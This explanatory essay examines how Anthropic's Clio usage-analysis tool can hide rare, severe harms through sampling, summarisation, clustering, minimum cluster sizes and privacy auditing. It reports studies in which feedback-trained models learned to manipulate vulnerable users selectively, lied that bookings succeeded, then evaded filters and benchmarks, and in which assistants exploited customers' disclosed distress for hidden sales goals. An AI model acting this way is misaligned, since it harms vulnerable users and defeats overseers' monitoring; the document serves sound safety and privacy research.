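# How privacy protections in AI usage analysis can hide rare, severe harms

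## Usage analysis and harms that fall on few people

Usage analysis is the study of real conversations with an AI assistant to learn what people use it for and what goes wrong. The companies that run the assistants do most of it because they hold the conversations. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published the design of its own tool. A language model reads the conversations, and the human analyst sees only short descriptions of groups of conversations, each with its share of the total. To protect users' privacy, the tool discards any group that is too small. This rule is sensible, but some of the worst harms an assistant could cause, such as talking someone in a crisis into a dangerous decision, may happen to very few people, and the tool will tend to discard those cases too.

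### Why companies analyse conversations without reading them

A company tests a model before releasing it, but testers can only check for problems they have thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool of the same name, now called Anthropic Insights, gives this as a main reason for looking at real use as well. A shorter post on the tool, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), gives an example. In late September 2024, the company found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to mass-produce spam for search engines. The network was visible only in the pattern across accounts, because no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic removed it. The company also ran the tool around the launch of a feature for operating a computer, and in the months before the 2024 US election, to look for harmful uses of Claude that nobody had foreseen.

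Staff could read the conversations instead, but Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons against this. People share sensitive personal and business information with assistants. Reviewers would face repetitive work and sometimes distressing material. Users also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, whereas running the tool over 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81. More money and better support for reviewers could ease the problems of scale and distress but not the privacy problem, so privacy is the main constraint on the design of these tools.

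The analyst gets a list of topics and their sizes. In an analysis of one million Claude conversations, the largest category, "Web and mobile application development", made up more than 10%. Much smaller categories covered dream interpretation, crossword hints and requests for Claude to run tabletop role-playing games. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design similar studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people handing consequential tasks to Claude. Nobody could open a conversation to check whether "consequential" was the right word, and Anthropic concedes that such labeling errors are hard to catch.

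### An invented example

Suppose a company samples 100,000 conversations and has a model answer the question "What does the user want help with?" for each one. This kind of question is called a facet. Other facets might be the language of the conversation or the user's emotional state. The tool then groups similar answers into clusters, such as 4,000 conversations about spreadsheet formulas and 1,400 about quarrels with partners and relatives. A model writes a title and a short summary for each cluster.

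The company has also set a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such tools, uses the same figure to illustrate Clio's rule. Real minimums apply to accounts as well as conversations, so that one person with many conversations cannot meet the minimum alone.

The sample contains 30 conversations in which the assistant encouraged users to stop taking psychiatric medication and to keep this from their families. They come from 11 people, all going through a bad time. The tool may group these conversations in their own cluster and then drop it because it has fewer than 50 conversations, which is called suppression. Or it may place them in the cluster of 1,400 family quarrels, because the facet concerns what users asked for and these users asked about their families. This is called absorption. The 30 conversations make up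 about 2% of that cluster, and its summary is "advice on conflict with partners and relatives". In both cases, the analyst sees nothing wrong in the output.

This is a tail harm, meaning one that is severe for the people it reaches but rare among all users or conversations. Here the rate is 0.03%, or three conversations in ten thousand. If the sample is representative and the service handles ten million conversations a week, about 3,000 of them involve this harm every week. Reading conversations at random is a poor way to find them, since someone who read 1,000 would have roughly a 74% chance of seeing none.

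### Why manipulation may concentrate on a small group

A coding error in an assistant's reply harms more or less anyone who asks that question, but the harm from manipulation depends much more on the user. Manipulation influences a person's beliefs, feelings or choices by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, and people differ in their weaknesses. A vulnerable user is someone whose state or circumstances, such as acute crisis or isolation, make them easier to influence. The same flattering reply may annoy one user and sway another who has nobody else to talk to.

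That alone would concentrate the damage. It gets worse if the assistant also behaves differently towards the people it can influence, because everyone else's conversations then contain no sign of the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how this could happen without anyone intending it.

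Companies usually tune language models on the judgments of paid annotators. Williams and colleagues began with the commercial appeal of using ratings from users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are free and plentiful, and they track satisfaction, which companies care about anyway. But a system that learns by reinforcement, or trial and reward, can increase its reward by influencing whatever produces it. When the reward is a user's rating, the system can get it by manipulating the user. Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if harmful means can win a positive rating from them.

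### The experiment by Williams and Carroll

The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation that resemble practical use:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent impulses, and would like to hear that giving in is all right.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event, and the booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see the error and tends to rate the chatbot badly for admitting it.
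- In *action-advice*, a user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, the simulated experience is pleasant and later ratings can rise.
- In *political-questions*, the user's wording gives away their opinion, and agreement earns a better rating.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. No human took part. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except in *action-advice*, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. The simulating model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability $p(r)$ that the simulating model gave to each number:

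$$R = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r \, p(r)$$

In each round of training, the researchers collected 160 conversations per environment and updated the model using the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up data because it needs only separate good and bad examples, not side-by-side comparisons.

When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medicine stolen from her pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep the theft out of the inventory. Gemma-2 models with up to 27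 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) behaved similarly, so the result is not specific to Llama.

A population in which everyone wants to be told to steal is unrealistic, so for *therapy-talk* the researchers mixed in users who preferred honest advice. The simulator rated replies differently for the two kinds of user, and the chatbot received different background notes about them. The notes described the first kind, the gameable users, as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank.

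Gameable users can steer the training even when they make up only 2% of users. If they appear in proportion, a batch of 160 conversations contains about three of theirs. These users rate validation very highly, so their conversations can rank among the ten best, which are the ones the model learns from. The model still behaves well towards the majority because it gets the highest total reward by giving both kinds of user what they like.

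The model learned to single out gameable users even without the word "gullible" in its notes, although the researchers tested this with an even split of users rather than with 2% gameable. When they removed the notes, the model picked up the difference from the user's own message. When they made the messages hard to tell apart, it struggled with one turn but managed with two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made many mistakes, with 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users being harmful. In another variant, the only clue to a user's group was favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to mistreat people who liked red, and did so faster than in the original set-up. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful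 at first.

This last result is the most troubling for usage analysis because no analyst would think to compare red with blue, though one might compare how an assistant treats anxious and calm users.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. Mixing standard safety data into every round, up to 75% of the training material, did little. They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The judge used a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale, and a fourth variant turned the rejected conversations into bad examples. Filtering often helped, with no variant clearly better than the others. In *booking-assistance*, it stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge failed to filter out the steering, even though it had access to the hidden error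 messages and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. In *therapy-talk*, the judge was good at removing the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Standard tests would have missed the harm. On benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The models trained with extra safety data scored better on the benchmarks but still behaved harmfully in *therapy-talk*. Another language model could recognise the blatant cases, but only when the researchers showed it conversations like those in training, which an outside tester would not have.

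The experiment's obvious weakness is that it used language models in place of real people, which Williams and colleagues attribute to cost and ethics. They decided in advance what a gameable user would reward, the booking tool failed every time, and they admit that the pleasant consequences of harmful actions in *action-advice* were unrealistic. They respond that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and that it needs only a small minority of users whose ratings reward it, which is easy to believe. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens to real users, and a company that gives user ratings little or no weight in training would run much less of this risk. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train for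 user feedback. There are too few cases for this to justify much more than further investigation.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, rebuilt three of the four environments, leaving out booking, and made half the users gameable. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and measured the gap between how strongly each model exploited gameable users and other users. In *therapy-talk*, larger models had smaller gaps (the rank correlation between size and gap was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). In *action-advice* and *political-questions*, larger models tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

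Differences in the prompts' cues partly explain the results. In *therapy-talk*, the prompt cast the model as a therapist and stated that the user was easily swayed, and larger models responded with more caution. In *action-advice*, the only hint was a validation-seeking writing style, which larger models were better at detecting and used. When the researchers rewrote *action-advice* to resemble therapy, stating the role and traits and removing the stylistic hint, the pattern moved close to that of *therapy-talk*. They also found that a model's replies before training barely predicted its behavior after training.

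Eshuijs and colleagues used a different training method, which compares several replies to the same message. It can reinforce only behavior that a model already produces fairly often, and they argue that this preserves some of the protection from earlier safety training. Their users were still simulated, their models were small by 2026 standards, and a correlation across 11 models is fragile. Half of the simulated users were gameable, so the study does not test the claim about rarity. It does add evidence that selective treatment does not depend on one model or one training method, and that greater capability can make it worse.

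Targeting can also happen without any training on ratings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied businesses that deploy an assistant on their website and give it a hidden sales goal. In their example, an airline customer choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's money worries as the reason to take it.

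The researchers tested 15 models on 540 such decisions. They compared customers who disclosed a weakness with matched customers who stated the opposite, and subtracted any difference that appeared when the models had no goal. Fourteen of the models pushed the goal, and 12 used disclosed distress or financial strain to do it. Across the nine open models, distress raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points and financial strain raised it by 10.4. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to ask made no difference. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the goal, which suggests that developers can prevent this behavior.

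The study measured what the assistant wrote in single replies to synthetic customers and did not test whether anyone would follow the advice. Money trouble is common, so the harm might not be rare if many businesses set such goals. The people affected would still be hard to see in usage analysis, because the cluster would probably have a title like "choosing between a refund and a voucher".

### A harm nobody sees, and a private life exposed

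A high minimum cluster size hides the 30 conversations about medication, but with a low one the output may reveal something about an identifiable person. *CanaryBench* (2026), a study of leaks in cluster summaries, gives a simple example in which a summary includes an email address beside the topic "anxiety medication side effects", so anyone who recognizes the address learns something about its owner's health.

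A leak can expose people without including a name or an address. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation as a privacy harm. This exposes every member, even though it singles nobody out. How small a group has to be before this becomes a problem depends on the subject. Anthropic compares twenty people who like swimming with twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship.

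The people in a tail-harm cluster are nearly always closer to the second kind, so both errors harm them. If the company published a cluster about users who had secretly stopped taking their medication, with enough detail to hint at a town or a support group, its safety staff could act on that detail. A controlling relative who already suspected that a family member was confiding in an assistant could act on it too.

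The errors also differ in how likely people are to discover them. A person whose secret was exposed may notice and complain. A harm that the tool suppressed does not appear in the output, so the company cannot easily tell how often it makes that mistake, and could easily conclude from a report that shows no harms that it never does.

### Discovery and directed counting

An analyst can use a tool like this in two different ways. Discovery means looking for patterns that nobody named in advance, which is how the spam network was found. Directed counting measures how often a named pattern occurs. The analyst writes a question with fixed answers, a model answers it for every conversation, and the tool adds up the answers.

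In the invented example, the question might be whether the assistant encouraged the user to stop a prescribed treatment. The answer would be yes for 30 conversations, whichever clusters they were in, so absorption into larger clusters could no longer hide them. Suppression still could, because Anthropic withholds categories as well as clusters when too few users fall into them. The company recommends fixed categories over open-ended clusters for measuring how common something is, partly because two runs over the same data produce different clusters. It suggests using the clusters afterwards to understand what each category contains.

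Unlike discovery, directed counting can pick up a small pattern, but only one that somebody has thought to ask about. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a company that counted lies about bookings would have seen its count fall after filtering, but would have had no way of knowing that the assistant was now talking customers out of their trips. Jiang and colleagues measured a similar weakness in detectors trained to spot exploitation. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks an exploitative reply above a harmless one, where random guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on all four kinds of customer disclosure scored 84%, while those trained on three and tested on the fourth scored 73%.

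A harm that is both rare and new is therefore hard to detect. Discovery leaves it out because it is too rare, and directed counting can't begin until someone knows what to count. People have to learn of the harm some other way, from a complaint, a news story, a laboratory experiment like the one with the simulated therapist, or a reviewer who reads a conversation flagged by a classifier, a cluster or a user report.

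## Minimum cluster sizes and the patterns they remove

An analyst can discover a harm with Clio only if the pattern gets through every stage between the raw conversations and the final list of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the prompts and settings for these stages, so a small group of harmed users can be traced through them. The group can drop out in five ways: the sample misses them, the summaries leave out the telling detail, the clustering merges them into a larger group, their cluster falls below the minimum size, or a privacy check deletes their cluster. The settings below date from 2024. The models have probably changed since, but in August 2026 Anthropic described the prompts as substantially the same.

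### Sampling

Clio starts with a random sample. For its general survey of Claude use, Anthropic took one million conversations from eight days in October 2024, all from individual Free and Pro accounts.

Anthropic's sampling method affects how likely long conversations are to be included in an analysis. For the general survey, it sampled conversations directly, so a two-message exchange and a two-hundred-message exchange had the same chance of selection. For some other analyses, including a comparison of languages, it sampled individual replies by the assistant and kept the conversations they came from, which favours long ones. If each reply has a 1% chance of selection, a conversation with 100 replies is included with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, compared with 1% if conversations are sampled directly at the same rate. Sampling replies would therefore make it much easier to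 catch manipulation that builds up over a long exchange, but the general survey, where an analyst would naturally look for unexpected patterns, sampled conversations directly.

A sample from one week also misses whatever happens in other weeks. In its June report on the economics of Claude use, Anthropic (2026) introduces telemetry that samples conversations every day. Daily sampling should help detect brief harms, such as those that follow a bad model update.

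### Facets and lost detail

Next, a model reads each sampled conversation and answers the facet questions. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. For the general survey, the question was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The model had to answer in at most two sentences, without names, places or any other proper nouns. Clio builds its clusters only from these answers.

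In one of the 30 invented conversations about medication, the user begins by complaining that his sister keeps checking whether he has taken his pills. Eighty messages later, the assistant has agreed that he would be better off without them and that she doesn't need to know. "The task is to give advice on a conflict with a sister" is a good answer to the facet question, but it doesn't mention the pills.

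The prompt partly counteracts this by telling the model to be specific about harmful or sensitive topics and not to hesitate over them. When Anthropic staff checked 200 summaries by hand, they judged 96% accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests, though the model usually kept the more harmful ones. This helps when the user asks for something harmful, but much less when the user asks for ordinary advice and gets harmful advice back.

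Anthropic has since added two warnings. The first is that the published accuracy figures come from facets about a conversation's topic. The original paper did not validate facets that ask a model to judge the assistant's behavior or the user's emotional state, which a researcher would want for studying manipulation. The second is that Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. If the pills came up halfway through a conversation about job applications, the conversation probably counts as one about job applications.

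### How clustering absorbs small groups

Clio turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding, using a model that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. The aim is to make this sum small:

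$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster it belongs to.

This method is hard on small groups. It has no category for leftovers, so every conversation has to join some cluster, however poor the fit. The number of centres is also fixed in advance, and a centre does more to shrink the sum in a crowded area than in a sparse one. Suppose two groups of $m$ and $M$ conversations have centres a distance $d$ apart. Giving them separate centres, instead of one shared centre, lowers the sum by

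$$\frac{mM}{m+M}\,d^2$$

For the 30 medication conversations beside 1,370 ordinary family quarrels, this comes to about $29d^2$. Dividing the 1,370 quarrels into two equal halves, with centres a distance $e$ apart, lowers the sum by about $343e^2$. A spare centre is therefore better spent on the quarrels unless $d$ is more than 3.4 times $e$. Clio would sooner separate "quarrels with partners" from "quarrels with parents" than give the medication conversations their own cluster, unless their summaries read very differently from the rest. (k-means doesn't always find the best arrangement, so this is only a tendency.)

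A larger $k$, the number of clusters, makes clusters smaller and gives rare topics a better chance of getting their own. Anthropic raises $k$ with the size of the sample, sometimes to many thousands, but doesn't publish the values. Its cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster. Tamkin and colleagues concede that the groupings can be poor for rare, outlying topics.

They manually checked 5,904 assignments across 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. That is a good result for a survey of topics, but 3% of a 1,400-conversation cluster is 42 conversations, so the 30 about medication would fall within the ordinary error and barely stand out.

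### Summaries and the hierarchy

A stronger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version) then names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 random answers from the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. It writes a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words, which should reflect most of the cluster's answers, not just one or two.

With 30 medication conversations among 1,400, the model would be shown about one of them on average. There is roughly a one-third chance that it sees none and about a 91% chance that it sees two or fewer. Even if the facet answers mentioned the pills, the model's instructions would usually call for leaving them out of the name.

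According to Anthropic, cluster names and descriptions tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations, so a label can sound more severe than the typical conversation in its cluster. A single answer about hidden medication might therefore affect the summary of the whole cluster. But an analyst could not rely on this, because it depends on which conversations are randomly sampled, and the same tendency produces labels that exaggerate minor problems.

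The last step arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. The model proposes broader categories, removes near-duplicates, places each cluster under the best fit and renames the categories to match. An analyst starts from a few dozen headings and can work down to thousands of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. One user asked for concepts that are real epistemologically but not metaphysically, and another wanted to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a model. Both requests ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A small harmful cluster might survive at the lowest level, but an analyst would need patience to find it under such a broad heading.

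Averages hide small groups in a similar way. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning) and compared each cluster's average with the output of their safety classifiers. If the 30 medication conversations all scored 5 and the other 1,370 scored 1, the cluster would average 1.09. They left clusters averaging below 1.75 off the published chart to keep it readable. A cluster of ones and fives would appear on the chart only if nearly a fifth of its conversations scored 5.

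### The four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues considered formal privacy guarantees hard to apply to a tool whose output is free text. They used four overlapping protections instead and measured how well they worked:

1. The model that answers the facet questions leaves out private information.
2. Clio keeps a cluster only if it has enough conversations and enough different accounts.
3. The model that describes the clusters also leaves out private information.
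4. Another model, the privacy auditor, reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

On 5,000 real conversations, the share containing private information fell from about 10% in the raw text to about 1.5% after the first layer. In the final cluster summaries the auditor found none. (A version of Clio for safety staff leaves out the minimums and the auditor.)

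One person's conversations can never meet the account minimum, however many there are. Suppose a lonely user has 60 harmful conversations with the assistant over three months. Even if Clio analysed every conversation on the service and grouped these 60 perfectly, it would drop the cluster because they all came from one account. The length of the conversations, the damage they did and how clearly they show the assistant misbehaving make no difference. The rule is meant to work this way, because a cluster built from one person's conversations would describe that person. As a result, Clio measures how widespread a pattern is and can miss severe harms that affect few people. In a 1% sample, there is also a 55% chance that none of the 60 conversations appears.

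The paper by Tamkin and colleagues requires each cluster to meet minimums for both unique users and conversations, as does the one study that gives numbers. The accompanying blog post mentions a minimum number of unique users "or" conversations, and under that rule the lonely user's 60 conversations could pass.

### What the minimum is

Anthropic does not seem to have published a general minimum for Clio. The published numbers come from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper of the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude for work. The paper counted a work task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This rule applied to one study of fairly harmless information, so other studies may well use higher minimums.

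Later publications are less specific about minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the Economic Index data of November 2025 gives minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country, but these determine which places get their own statistics, not which clusters are kept. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says only that each insight represents "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would raise the minimums substantially in future studies, but did not give the old or new values.

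Tamkin and colleagues keep $k$ secret because someone who knew it could estimate how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed by not forming its own cluster. The same argument would apply to the minimums. It is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the company from working out how large a harm could get without appearing in a published analysis.

### When the auditor deletes a cluster

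A cluster that meets the minimum size can still fail the auditor's review. The auditor rates each cluster's name and description from 1 (could identify an individual or a small group) to 5 (entirely general). The lowest acceptable rating is 3, which means that the text narrows things down to a few thousand people.

The auditor doesn't remove topics for being distressing. In its prompt's examples, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, as does sexual role-play with themes of non-consent. A request for help with a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town gets a 2. A cluster called "encourage users to stop psychiatric medication" would therefore pass.

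The problem arises when a cluster's most revealing feature is specific. Suppose the harmed users all belonged to one online support group, or all arrived through one small company's wellness app. An investigator would most want to know this, but a description that mentioned it would probably rate a 2. The earlier layers would normally have removed the name already, so the cluster would survive without its most useful fact. Tamkin and colleagues expect to lose some clusters about public figures and organisations in this way, and they accept this loss to protect privacy.

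On a test set of 1,237 descriptions, about half of them with invented private details added, the auditor was right 98% of the time. The test measured how well the auditor recognises private information, but not how many useful clusters it removes.

People also check the results that Anthropic shares with outsiders. In the 2026 pilot with three research groups, Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.33% of the clusters, which held between 2.96% and 4.28% of the conversations. Most of the misuse remained in the results, and the redactions concerned how users had got around safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and briefly why, so they knew roughly what was missing.

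### Suppression leaves a gap and absorption does not

Suppression is also visible in the published data, though less clearly. If Clio drops clusters that together hold 4% of the sample, the remaining clusters add up to 96%. In the Economic Index data, such conversations appear under the label "not_classified", which Anthropic uses both for data removed to protect privacy and for conversations that the model couldn't classify. Sometimes a reader can work out what is missing. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration.

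That only works where the categories are fixed in advance. With open-ended clusters, the size of the gap is known but not what it contains. It includes everyone whose use of the assistant was unusual that week, such as a beekeeper with a question about a rare mite, and a harm that affects ten people in a million conversations would add 0.001% to it. A company could still investigate the gap under stricter access rules and track whether it grows.

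Absorption leaves no such sign in the table. The medication conversations count towards the cluster of family quarrels, the shares add up to 100%, and every number is correct, so an analyst who doubted the result would have nothing to check.

Anthropic merges some undersized clusters until they meet the minimum instead of dropping them, and it warns that the merged clusters can combine distinct activities. If the medication cluster merged with just one other, the new description might mention both, and the analyst would learn something that suppression would have hidden. If it merged with ten others, the description would probably be too vague for the analyst to notice the medication activity. Merging makes the output more complete, but it also shrinks the gap that would have shown that something was missing.

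### An invented example with numbers

How large a group must be to appear depends on sampling, the minimum cluster size and how the group is spread across clusters. The figures in this example are invented.

A service handles 100 million conversations in a month, and the company analyses a random 1%, or one million. The assistant has encouraged 200 users to cut off their families, in five conversations each. A cluster must include at least 25 users.

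A given conversation has a 99% chance of not being in the sample, so all five of a user's conversations stay out of it with probability $0.99^5$. The expected number of affected users with at least one conversation in the sample is

$$200 \times (1 - 0.99^5) \approx 9.8$$

About ten of the 200 users appear in the sample, usually with one conversation each. Even if the summaries describe the harm clearly and k-means puts all of these conversations in a cluster of their own, the cluster is about 15 users short of the 25-user minimum, and Clio drops it. The chance that the sample would include 25 or more of the 200 users is about one in 50,000.

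The cluster would come closer to passing under the rule from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, which requires at least five accounts and 15 conversations. Its ten users would meet the account minimum, but its ten conversations would not meet the conversation minimum. It would have about an 8% chance of passing.

Suppose the harm affects 2,000 people. About 98 of them appear in the sample, nearly four times the minimum. If they share one cluster, the analyst sees it. But people whom an assistant is isolating from their families ask about different things, such as a wedding invitation, money, religion or a custody dispute. Anthropic notes that small differences in how the model words its answers can also split one topic across several clusters. The table shows the case where the affected users divide evenly among clusters that contain nobody else.

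| Affected users | Expected in the sample | Separate clusters | Users in each | With a minimum of 25 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 10 | Dropped |
| 2,000 | 98 | 1 | 98 | Shown |
| 2,000 | 98 | 4 | about 25 | Each has a slightly less than even chance |
| 2,000 | 98 | 5 | about 20 | Each has about a 13% chance |
| 2,000 | 98 | 10 | about 10 | Almost certainly all dropped |

With five clusters, there is about an even chance that at least one meets the minimum size. The analyst would then see a pattern with about 25 users, or about 500 if scaled up to the whole service, when the real number is 2,000. Partial suppression could mislead the analyst more than complete suppression, because they would think they had found the harm and that it was small.

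If the minimum were 100 users instead of 25, all of these patterns would be less likely to appear. Even the 2,000 people in a single cluster would have slightly less than a 50% chance of appearing.

The group is more likely to appear if its members are heavy users. If each affected user has one relevant conversation, it takes 2,500 of them for an expected 25 to be in the sample. If each has five, it takes about 510, and if each has 50, about 63. This is somewhat reassuring, since people who come to depend on an assistant presumably talk to it a lot.

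The company could also analyse more conversations. At the price estimated by Tamkin and colleagues, a sample of one million costs roughly $490 and all 100 million would cost about $49,000, which is not much for a large AI company. With a 10% sample, about 82 of the 200 users would appear, well above the minimum if they formed a single cluster. Missing a rare pattern in the sample is therefore the cheapest of the five ways of losing it to fix. However, a larger sample doesn't help if the summaries left out the harm, and the clusters still have to be fine enough to separate the group from its neighbours. Random sampling also protects users by making it harder to plant conversations that are grouped with a particular person's.

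### What the 94% accuracy test measured

Anthropic's best-known evidence for Clio's accuracy is a test on synthetic data. Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, based on 20 broad categories such as "financial planning and investment". Clio summarised and clustered them without knowing the categories. Tamkin and colleagues then gave Clio the 20 category names and had it assign each of its clusters to one. This put 94% of the conversations in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

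The test shows that summarising and clustering preserve a conversation's broad topic across many languages, which is what a survey of common uses needs. It could not have shown much about rare patterns. With 20 categories, the average category held nearly a thousand conversations, or 5% of the data. A harm at the medication example's rate of 0.03% would appear in about six conversations. Misplacing all six would have lowered Clio's accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

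A companion test used 19,488 conversations in 18 concerning categories, including dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. Accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write and describe such material and part to overlap between the categories. The lower score is a reason to expect more errors on harmful material than on ordinary topics. But these categories were also large, with about a thousand conversations each, so the test provides little evidence about harmful material that is also scarce.

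Tamkin and colleagues measured in detail how much private information the four layers remove, but they do not report recall for rare patterns, meaning the share of small, known patterns that still appear in the final output. There does not seem to be a published test by anyone else. Such a test would not be hard to build from their synthetic data. One could plant 10, 50 or 200 conversations about a specific harm among the ordinary ones, spread them over invented accounts, and count how often the harm is named in a surviving cluster. *CLIOPATRA* offers only weak, indirect evidence. Its attackers planted conversations meant to land in the same cluster as a target's, and this became harder as the number of conversations in the system grew.

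Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. Their example of a rare pattern is a single case of extreme misuse, which makes the limitation sound smaller than it is. In the invented example, 200 people were effectively hidden, and 2,000 could be too if the topics of their conversations were different enough.

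## Why the minimums cannot simply be lowered

If a minimum of 25 users hides 200 harmed people, lowering it to five or removing it would reveal some harmed groups, but it would also reveal small groups of users who weren't harmed. Anthropic has a minimum because rare topics may be specific to individuals.

Clio's other three privacy layers depend on a language model to judge what is private. The minimum only counts accounts and conversations, so it still works when a model misjudges a detail. It also keeps the summaries general, because hardly any personal detail is common enough in a cluster of 1,400 conversations to reach the summary. In a cluster of 11 conversations from five accounts, one person could have written seven of them, and an accurate summary would then describe that person.

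### What a small cluster can reveal

In August 2026, Anthropic published the threat model it uses to check data before release, meaning a description of who might attack the data, what they want and what they can do. The attacker is based on the "motivated intruder" of the UK's data protection regulator, a competent person who wants to identify someone in the data and will use any public resource to do it. Anthropic assumes that this person also has the most capable AI models and knows how the study worked, including its questions, sample size and dates. It lists four harms:

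- **Identity linkage** connects a named person to their use of Claude, for example by showing that they discussed their bankruptcy with it.
- **Attribute disclosure** reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never states it.
- **Small-group disclosure** attaches a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation.
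- **Organisational disclosure** exposes an identifiable organisation's private activity, such as a company's unannounced product plans.

A minimum cluster size is meant to provide something like k-anonymity, the property that every released group covers at least $k$ people who cannot be told apart. This helps most against identity linkage, which means matching a record to a person. If an intruder knows their neighbour is one of 20 people in a cluster, they can't tell which conversation is the neighbour's. But if all 20 asked how to leave a partner, the intruder still learns that the neighbour did.

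Suppose a company analyses all its conversations and publishes a cluster of 20 people who belong to one online support group and have secretly stopped their medication. If the group has 40 members, anyone who knows that a person is a member can infer a 50% chance that they stopped. More generally, if a cluster covers $n$ members of a recognisable group of $N$ people, the chance is $n/N$. If the description doesn't mention the support group, $N$ is the whole user base, and the same 20 people are well hidden.

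Anthropic's comparison of swimmers with people ending a relationship suggests that no single minimum is safe for every subject. Under Anthropic's threat model, an attack can succeed just by narrowing a cluster to a few real candidates.

Some very small numbers can be published without harming privacy. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. That is about five conversations at most, but an intruder could not identify anyone from the percentage alone.

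An intruder with AI tools can sometimes identify people from detailed anonymised data. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews about people's views and use of AI. Tianshi Li, a professor at Northeastern University, re-identified some of the participants and described the method in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026). Northeastern University (2026) reported that Li used an off-the-shelf language model. The interview script had assured some participants that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Interview transcripts contain far more detail than cluster summaries, so this doesn't show that Clio's output is unsafe, but it does support Anthropic's decision to assume a capable attacker.

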